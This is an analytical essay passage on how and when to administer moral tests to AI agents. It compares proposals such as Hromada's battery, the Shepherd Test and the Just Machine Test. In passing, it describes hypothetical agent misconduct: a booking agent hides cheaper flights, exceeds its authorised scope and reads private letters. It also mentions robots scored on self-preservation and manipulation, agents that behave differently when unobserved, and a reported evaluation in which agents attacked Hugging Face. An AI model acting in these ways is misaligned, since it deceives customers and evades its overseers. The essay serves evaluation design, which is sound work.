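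The scores depend on very little, since only poverty distinguishes the two children in the example. A teacher would also want to know who owned the toy, who had played with it last and whether either child was upset. An agent with more rules could take these facts into account, but it would then need a way to settle conflicts between the rules. Allen and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint that designers could use: hard ones, which the agent must never violate, and soft ones, which it may stretch to serve other goals. Someone would still have to decide whether ownership is a hard or a soft constraint.

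### From acceptable answers to competence

A machine can give acceptable answers without moral competence. Evaluators can test for that competence by dividing it into parts, as an intelligence test battery does with intelligence. An agent that acts well in a new situation has to do at least four things: notice that the situation raises a moral question, judge what matters in it, act on that judgement, and give an honest account of its reasons. The table shows how evaluators might test each of these in a travel-booking agent.

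| Part of competence | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Ask for the cheapest hotel for a school trip, when the cheapest has just failed a fire inspection |
| Judging | Ask whether an agent should tell a customer about a cheaper flight |
| Acting | Let the agent make a booking on which its owner earns more if it stays silent about the cheaper flight |
| Explaining | Ask the agent why it chose that flight, and compare the answer with records of what it did |

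Most of the tests so far concentrate on judging. The judges in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues also rated explanations, but only of somebody else's behaviour. The action version of the Moral Turing Test covers acting. None of the tests covers noticing very well, because asking whether something is wrong reveals that there is a moral issue. Such issues can easily go unmentioned. In an example from Aharoni and colleagues, a request for new car recommendations doesn't look like a moral question, although the answer can affect the environment.

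Noticing possible harm is important for safety. Allen and colleagues compare a system that does harm through ignorance to a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, but the fire can still hurt people. Allen and colleagues conclude that a complex autonomous system has to recognise the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose accordingly.

An evaluator also needs cases that the designer didn't plan for. *Moral competency in autonomous agents* classes robots with built-in precautions as "implicit ethical agents". Such robots avoid harm in the cases their designers considered, but no designer can anticipate every situation. Well-known dilemmas are therefore poor test material. In the trolley problem, a driver can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. This dilemma has been a standard example in ethics courses for decades, and a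 language model has probably read many answers to it.

Changing the details of a case can help separate reasoning from memory. In the kindergarten example, the evaluator could first change the colour of the toy, which shouldn't affect the decision, and then make the other child its owner, which probably should. A competent agent would give the same answer to the original case and the colour change, but a different answer when the owner changes. An agent that always favours the poor child would fail on that last version. An agent that tossed a coin each time would produce the right pattern in a quarter of cases, but given five sets of questions, it would get all five right only about once in a thousand attempts.

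The evaluator has to decide which changes are morally relevant, which brings back a milder form of the disagreement that the Moral Turing Test was supposed to avoid. People who disagree about whether a poor child should get the toy can still agree that the toy's colour is irrelevant.

An agent can also fail such a test for non-moral reasons. If it forgets who owns the toy, it will probably answer the third version wrongly even if it respects property. The evaluator should first ask a factual question, such as whose toy it is. Moral competence usually depends on other abilities, which affects where a moral stage can go in a battery.

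Researchers also disagree about whether emotion belongs on the list. The Stoics, as Allen and colleagues recount, saw it as a danger to good moral decisions, but more recent work on emotional intelligence suggests that rational behaviour depends on it. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this before testing a machine. They can check whether a care robot slows down when a patient is frightened without knowing whether the robot feels anything.

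Acting is the hardest part to test. A travel-booking agent may say that customers deserve to hear about cheaper flights and then keep quiet about them when its owner would lose money. The best evidence would come from real or realistic bookings in which honesty would lose the owner money and the agent doesn't know that anyone is checking. Evaluators would need many such bookings, because an agent that deceives one customer in a hundred has about a 90% chance of deceiving no one in ten bookings. Even with 100 bookings, that chance is more than a third.

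### Competence and standing

Sparrow (2004), in *The Turing triage test*, proposes a test with a similar name but a different purpose, which is to determine whether a machine has moral standing comparable to a human's. Triage means deciding which patients to treat first and, in the worst case, which of two people to save. Sparrow replaces one of the two people with a machine. The machine has comparable moral standing if the choice is still a real dilemma, but not if everybody would save the human without hesitation.

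In this test, people decide what they would owe the machine. The machine doesn't have to judge anything or behave well. An owner might be able to delete a booking program without wronging it, even if the program treats every customer honestly.

A moral sub-test can help show whether a machine would respect people's rights. Hromada also proposes using it to help decide the machine's standing, meaning whether it should have rights of its own.

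## Where the moral test is placed

A designer who wants a moral test has to decide when agents should take it. Moral judgement may depend on other skills. A travel-booking agent that can't tell a refund from a fee will answer questions about fair refunds badly whatever its values, so there is a case for testing its comprehension first. But agents may also gain power by passing tests. If passing the earlier ones gives the agent access to customers' money, a moral test at the end comes too late to protect them.

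The five main proposals are to make the moral test one test among equals, the last stage, part of every stage, a condition of use, or separate from the battery.

### One test among equals

In Hromada's scheme, the moral test is one of nine, and an agent must pass all nine to earn the top label. The main advantage is that he doesn't have to settle whether moral judgement comes before or after language or spatial skill, because a dishonest agent can't earn the label whatever the order.

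However, the veto protects people only from what the top label would allow. Hromada also proposes "certain legal rights" for an agent with the basic label F21TT18M, which shows only that young women couldn't tell it from young men. An agent might earn that label by chatting about films, and so gain legal rights before anyone had tested its morals.

Treating the nine tests as equals also makes a missing label hard to interpret. An agent would lack the label if it were honest but couldn't dance, or if it danced well but lied. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with their savings would learn very little from the label's absence.

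Hromada's notation offers a way to avoid both problems. A bank could ignore the top label and ask for one that contains "mo", which an agent can get only by passing a moral test. Each age group also has its own set of tests, so an agent that qualified as AAA15 and later as AAA21 would take a moral test both times. This is similar to the proposals for repeated testing, except that Hromada doesn't require an agent to start at the lower age.

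### The last stage

In *The Shepherd Test*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney propose a test for AI systems far more capable than the agents around them. They worry that such a system might treat weaker beings, including people, the way people treat animals. Many people, for example, love their dogs, eat pigs and justify both. The name refers to a shepherd, who cares for a flock and defends it but sometimes has to make sacrifices.

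The main example is a household robot that works alongside three simpler machines: a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The robot earns rewards only for how well the house runs, and it has no rules about how to treat the other machines. The table lists some of the behaviour evaluators would look for.

| Kind of behaviour | Example |
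|---|---|
| Care | Frees the cleaning robot or nudges the pet towards its charger |
| Control | Keeps the pet out of rooms unnecessarily |
| Use | Uses the toy robot to block the sunlight |
| Self-preservation | Refuses to help when its own battery is low |
| Moral discretion | Rescues the toy robot before finishing the cleaning |

The robot receives four scores from 0 to 1. They measure care that brings it no direct benefit, manipulation of the others for its own benefit, use of the others as tools, and the quality of its ethical reasoning about how it affects them. A care home could compare the scores of several robots and avoid a manipulative one, but because the test has no pass mark, an evaluator couldn't use it as it stands to stop an agent from moving to the next stage.

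An earlier version had a strange pass rule. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025), an agent needs scores far above 0.5 for using others, controlling them and preserving itself, but only a moderate score for care. If the thresholds were 0.8 for the first three and 0.4 for care, a robot that scored 0.9 on each of the first three and 0.5 on care would pass, while a gentle robot that scored 0.2 on each of the first three and 0.9 on care would fail. Yet the same paper says that an agent that passed would recognise the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it.

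The published version drops this rule and replaces the score for self-preservation with the one for ethical reasoning. But it still defines success as alignment with how humans treat animals, though it says this treatment is not a blueprint for how AI should treat humans. A robot that ran the equivalent of a factory farm, and could justify it, might count as a success. The test therefore seems more useful for identifying domineering agents than for confirming that an agent is good.

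There is still a good argument for testing how an agent treats the weak. An agent that deals honestly with its equals may only be afraid of retaliation. A toy robot can't retaliate, so helping it is better evidence of concern for others. (It isn't perfect evidence, because a robot that leaves a broken toy on the floor hasn't obviously wronged anybody.)

Such a test also demands a lot of the agent, which has to understand what weaker agents believe and want and where they are vulnerable. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) point out that people don't generally regard animals or children as moral agents, although they do owe them moral consideration. If moral agency requires something like adult intelligence, a simple program is not a suitable subject for a moral test.

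If the moral test waits until a system far outclasses other agents, the system may also outclass its examiners. Bouneffouf and colleagues add to the danger by requiring the system to pursue its own survival, and even its own replication, so that caring for others can mean giving something up. Developers would have to give a very capable system these drives to find out whether it could be trusted with them.

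Bouneffouf and colleagues could reply that they recommend simulations, where the victims are virtual. An agent also doesn't have to be superintelligent to have power over something weaker. The household robot only has to be more capable than a toy, and a fairly modest language model could tutor a weaker one while evaluators check whether it teaches or exploits its pupil. The reply is convincing, but it removes much of the reason for putting the test last.

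The philosopher James Moor also puts the most demanding kind of morality at the top of his four levels of ethical agent. The table is based on Czyszczoń's *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (2025).

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Has good or bad effects | A watch that helps its owner to be punctual |
| Implicit ethical agent | Has safeguards that its designers built in | A cash machine that won't pay out more than the account holds |
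| Explicit ethical agent | Recognises conflicts between values and uses ethical norms to settle them | Research prototypes such as "Jeremy" and "W.D." |
| Full ethical agent | Has self-awareness, intentions and free will, and can tell right from wrong | A mentally healthy adult; no machine so far |

Moor defines his top level, full ethical agents, by their internal properties, whereas the Shepherd Test mostly examines behavior. A test for full ethical agents would have to detect free will, and philosophers disagree about whether it matters. According to Czyszczoń, Daniel Dennett would accept the right cognitive processes as enough, while David Chalmers thinks moral responsibility requires conscious experience.

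Machines below Moor's top level also need moral tests, because no machine would ever be tested if the test were reserved for that level. An evaluator can check that a cash machine does not pay out too much, even though the machine does not understand theft. Czyszczoń classifies most current AI applications, from self-driving cars to content filters, as implicit ethical agents, so this simple kind of test may be the one most of them need.

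Moor's levels aren't a true sequence either. A language model may be able to discuss a conflict between honesty and kindness at length and still have no reliable safeguard against emptying somebody's bank account. Passing a test for explicit ethical agents wouldn't show that it could pass one for implicit agents.

### A test at every stage

Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj connect the ethical development of an AI system to its cognitive development. They combine Kohlberg's stages of reasoning about justice with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work on empathy. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a chapter by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) with Bugaj and Joel Pitt, assigns logical coherence and Kant's categorical imperative (the rule that people should act only on principles they could want everybody to follow) to the formal stage, in which a learner can reason abstractly.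 Both come only with what the chapter calls the mature approach to ethics.

A younger system has to start with its own experience. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel recommend that a system see examples of its principles in what it does and observes. A system that hadn't yet learned to share would get little from instruction about the nature of justice.

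Goertzel and Bugaj's theory concerns development, but it suggests a series of tests. An evaluator might first check whether a young system shares a toy and notices when a playmate is upset. A more advanced system would have to explain why sharing is fair and apply the same principle to strangers. In this theory, maturity requires both logic and empathy, so a system that argued well about fairness but never noticed distress would fail the later test.

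Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen place machines along two axes, without relying on a theory of childhood. Yale Scientific describes the axes as autonomy, or what a machine has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, or which inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has enough autonomy to turn on a furnace. A program that advises doctors about medical ethics might be very sensitive but have no power to act.

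Machines near the bottom of both axes have what Wallach calls operational morality, because their designers can foresee the situations they will meet and program suitable responses. As machines gain autonomy and meet situations nobody foresaw, they need functional morality, the capacity to assess moral questions for themselves. Wallach and Allen think there is a lot of room between operational morality and genuine moral agency, so a machine can take meaningful tests long before it becomes a full moral agent.

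The axes suggest that, in a layered battery, an agent should gain more autonomy only after it has shown enough sensitivity to use that autonomy well. The table applies this rule to the travel-booking agent.

| Next permission | What the agent must show first |
|---|---|
| Recommend flights | It mentions a cheaper flight that earns its owner less |
| Change reservations | It checks with a family before giving up their seats together |
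| Spend customers' money | It stops when a customer has clearly misunderstood the price |
| Settle complaints alone | It admits a mistake that nobody else has noticed |

Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü similarly argue in *Robots* that artificial morality has to come in degrees, depending on a machine's agency, autonomy and intelligence. The moral demands on a search engine are fairly simple, while a program that trades cars or stocks also needs to follow the norms of trading, such as not cheating one person to enrich another. They expect developers to improve machines over many rounds, testing agents of increasing intelligence and moral competence in real situations.

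This approach is attractive because it takes both skill and power into account. Evaluators don't give an agent a test it can't understand, and the agent doesn't get a new power until it has passed a suitable test.

But each stage needs its own test and standard, and an agent that takes many moral tests may learn what examiners like to see. The link to human development is also doubtful. A language model can explain the categorical imperative without ever having shared anything, so it might do well on the most advanced of Goertzel and Bugaj's stages and badly on the earliest.

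A supporter could answer that this is why evaluators should test every stage. If a model can recite Kant and still grabs the toy, a single advanced test would have missed the problem. The worry about the order of development also disappears if the tests depend on permissions, as in the table above. An agent that is about to spend money needs to handle money honestly, no matter when it learned its other skills.

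### A condition of use

In *Just Machine Test (JMT)*, Krzanowski and Trombik (2017) connect the moral test to the decision to use a machine. They want to verify that the machine is safe for its intended use and that its tendency to do harm is as small as reasonably possible. They don't claim that a machine that passes has moral standing or is responsible for what it does, so their proposal avoids Hromada's difficult step from passing a test to having rights.

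The proposed test for machines has three parts and is compared to the licensing of airline pilots, who have to learn theory, show practical skill and spend time in a junior position.

1. **Interview.** Examiners discuss ethics with the machine and may also inspect its internal workings.
2. **Situational tests.** The machine makes its own decisions, first in staged scenes, then in controlled real situations, and finally in open-ended ones.
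3. **Apprenticeship.** The machine works in real conditions under close supervision.

Krzanowski and Trombik put most weight on the situational tests and suggest learning from experiments on people. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. In another experiment, researchers left a coin in a phone booth and observed whether people who found it were more willing to help a passer-by. The participants didn't know what the researchers were studying, so they had little reason to fake their behavior. Like the trolley problem, both experiments are probably too familiar to language models, so examiners would have to invent new situations.

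The scoring is unfinished. Krzanowski and Trombik ask what it would mean for a machine to be 30% ethical, and they think any pass mark below 100% is open to dispute. However, no number of trials can show that a machine is 100% ethical. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are good evidence only that the rate of harm is below one in 1,000, so a bank using such a machine to make a million payments a year could still make hundreds of harmful ones.

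The proposal also has conflicting aims. Krzanowski and Trombik want the machine to be safe for its intended use, but they say passing a test for nurses wouldn't count, because they want to measure general moral aptitude. A hospital doesn't need to know how its robot would behave as a ship's captain. If the certificate allows only one kind of use, a narrow test is cheaper and probably more informative.

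A more serious objection is that a machine can do harm before anyone decides to release it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still taking an evaluation. Even the apprenticeship puts a machine into real conditions before it has passed.

Krzanowski and Trombik could respond by counting every such step as a use. Training with internet access, work inside the company, supervised work for customers and general release would then each have their own condition. Supervisors could step in during the apprenticeship. This makes the proposal safer, but it also replaces the single test before release with a test at every stage.

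Somebody also has to enforce the condition. Krzanowski and Trombik expect companies to refuse responsibility for their machines' misconduct, as software companies have done for faulty programs. A developer that sets the condition and judges its own compliance has an obvious reason to be lenient.

### Scope and obedience

Suppose a developer holds back a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (what it has permission to do) in internal tests. For example, a travel-booking agent exceeds its scope if a customer asks it to find a flight and it also cancels the customer's hotel.

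The developer is in effect applying a condition of use that concerns the agent's conduct more than its skill. But an agent can stay within scope without acting well, as some cases involving the travel-booking agent show.

| | Stays within its scope | Exceeds its scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts well** | Books the cheapest suitable flight | Calls an ambulance for a customer who has collapsed |
| **Acts badly** | Hides a cheaper flight because its owner told it to | Reads a customer's private letters to find out how much they would pay |

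Unlike a scope test, which distinguishes the two columns, a moral test should distinguish the two rows. A perfectly obedient agent would pass the scope test and still hide the cheaper flight. In Milgram's experiment, it would have kept giving shocks to the end, as 26 of the 40 participants did.

Respect for limits can be part of moral competence. A house guest who leaves a locked drawer alone because its contents are private has a moral reason, while one who does so because there is a camera in the room does not. Evaluators could look for this difference by testing an agent with and without apparent supervision. An agent that exceeds its scope may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, which is a failure of comprehension rather than a moral failure.

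Obedience and conscience also conflict less often than the table suggests, because an agent can usually refuse to do wrong without exceeding its scope. Milgram's participants needed no special powers to stop giving shocks. The travel-booking agent can decline to hide the cheaper flight and tell its owner why, without having to break into the owner's computer to warn past customers. The hard cases are those where doing nothing is harmful, such as when the customer has collapsed. The owner can prevent many of these conflicts by authorising the agent to call for help in an emergency.

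Unlike most moral tests, a scope test can be graded without first agreeing about ethics, because evaluators compare a record of what the agent did with a list of what it was allowed to do. This makes it a sensible early test for an agent whose judgement nobody trusts yet, and a developer has good reason to hold back a model that fails it. But the test mainly measures obedience. An agent that loyally served a dishonest owner would pass, so a model that passes may still have poor moral judgement.

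### Outside the battery

The last proposal is to keep moral tests out of the competence battery. Most batteries have no moral part, but Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave a system's values to other tests. The main reason is that a capable agent may still behave badly, as a brilliant accountant may embezzle. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, who want ethics built into robots, warn that highly intelligent agents without ethical qualities can easily become unscrupulous and destructive. Skill at moral argument doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Antipov notes that an elaborate justification may be a sign of thinking, but it doesn't show whether the act was moral.

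The two kinds of test also need different scoring. In a test of ability, an agent's best performance is informative, so solving a very hard equation once in three attempts is impressive. In a test of conduct, the lapses matter most, because an agent that steals from one customer in three is dishonest even if it treats the other two honestly. Resits raise the same problem, since a second attempt may reveal an ability that the agent had all along, but behaving well on a second attempt doesn't cancel an earlier theft.

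Moral disagreement is another reason to keep the moral score separate from the others. According to *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* (2015), mainstream ethical theories are a poor basis for AI because they aim at universal and absolute principles, and an approach based on dialogue would be more helpful. If so, an examiner can't mark moral answers the way they would mark arithmetic. Adding a disputed moral score to nine or ten fairly objective ones would make the whole result disputable.

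This argument is weaker than it seems, because people agree about many of the cases that matter most in practice. Hardly anyone thinks a travel-booking agent should be allowed to charge customers twice. Evaluators could set a pass mark for such cases. For controversial cases, they could describe what the agent does without grading it.

Separating the tests is also risky in practice, because a busy buyer may look only at the competence results. An agent certified as "autonomous" sounds trustworthy, even if nobody has checked whether it tells the truth.

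Supporters of separate tests could answer that schools already deal with this problem. A school may check a teacher's qualifications and criminal record separately, and a doctorate doesn't make up for a conviction for assault. This works as long as the school insists on both checks before the teacher meets a class. So there is a good case for reporting moral results separately, but someone still has to decide when the agent takes the moral test.

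### Whether moral judgement needs earlier skills

Moral tests vary in how many earlier skills they require, and the closer a test comes to full moral judgement, the stronger the case for giving it late. A cash machine can respect a limit without understanding it. To notice that a cheap hotel is unsafe for a school trip, an agent has to read the inspection report and know what fire doors are for. The Shepherd Test requires still more, because the agent has to understand the needs of others and justify how it treats them.

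This supports placing the Shepherd Test at the end and counts against a demanding moral test at the start. It is compatible with Hromada's view, which allows any order, and with designs that make the moral test harder at each stage. It is also compatible with Krzanowski and Trombik's test, because that test comes after the developer has finished most of the work.

However, evaluators shouldn't base the list of earlier skills on human development. Toddlers learn not to hit long before they learn fractions, which fits Hromada's view of moral intelligence as an early ability. Language models have developed differently. GPT-4 wrote moral explanations that people preferred to students' answers, while the later GPT-4o answered only about half of the questions about hidden objects correctly. Yampolskiy and Fox add that some of the usual ethical considerations may fail even for a machine of human-level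 ability if its mental architecture is deeply inhuman.

The need for earlier skills is also a weaker reason for a late moral test than it first appears. Taking a comprehension test doesn't teach an agent to comprehend, and a finished agent already has whatever skills it will have, so it could take the moral test first. If it failed, the evaluators could test its comprehension to find out why. They only need to wait if the agent is still learning, or if they want to avoid paying for a moral test of agents that wouldn't understand it.

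### Whether passing gives the agent power

The order of the tests matters for safety when passing one gives the agent new permissions, or when the agent keeps learning between tests and becomes more capable even without them. Many developers now work in stages of this kind. Passing a test doesn't always make an agent more dangerous, though. A robot that passes a vision test in a sealed laboratory and then goes back into its box can do no more harm than before.

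An invented example shows how much the timing of a moral test can matter. Suppose the travel-booking agent can earn three permissions. A dishonest agent would do $10 of damage by reading messages, $100 by making reservations and $10,000 by spending money. Evaluators have a simple moral test that even an immature agent can take, which catches half of the dishonest agents, and a demanding one that relies on the agent's other skills and catches 80%.

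| When the agent takes a moral test | Average damage per dishonest agent |
|---|---|
| Demanding test after it has used all three permissions | $10,110 |
| Simple test before the first permission, and no other | $5,055 |
| Demanding test before it may spend money, and no other | $2,110 |
| Demanding test before it gets any permission | $2,022 |
| Simple test before each of the first two permissions, demanding test before the third | $530 |

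The first row shows what can go wrong with a test for agents that are already powerful, such as the Shepherd Test. Hromada's veto would lead to the result in the fourth row if nobody granted rights before all nine results were in. But the agent would do no useful work until then, and a developer who is still training it may not be able to give it the demanding test so early. The Just Machine Test could lead to the result in the third or fourth row, depending on what counts as use. A moral test outside the battery could lead to the result in any row.

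Testing at every stage gives the lowest average damage, $530, but that figure assumes that the tests are independent. If the same agents passed both simple tests, and the demanding test caught every agent the simple ones would catch, the average damage would be $2,055, which is hardly better than giving the demanding test once, before the agent may spend money. The extra tests would also reject more of the honest agents, about 14% if each of the three tests wrongly failed 5%.

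Evaluators who test repeatedly should therefore use different kinds of moral test. Three interviews would probably all miss the same persuasive agents. A scope test, a staged booking in which honesty costs the owner money, and a month of supervised work are more likely to catch different agents.
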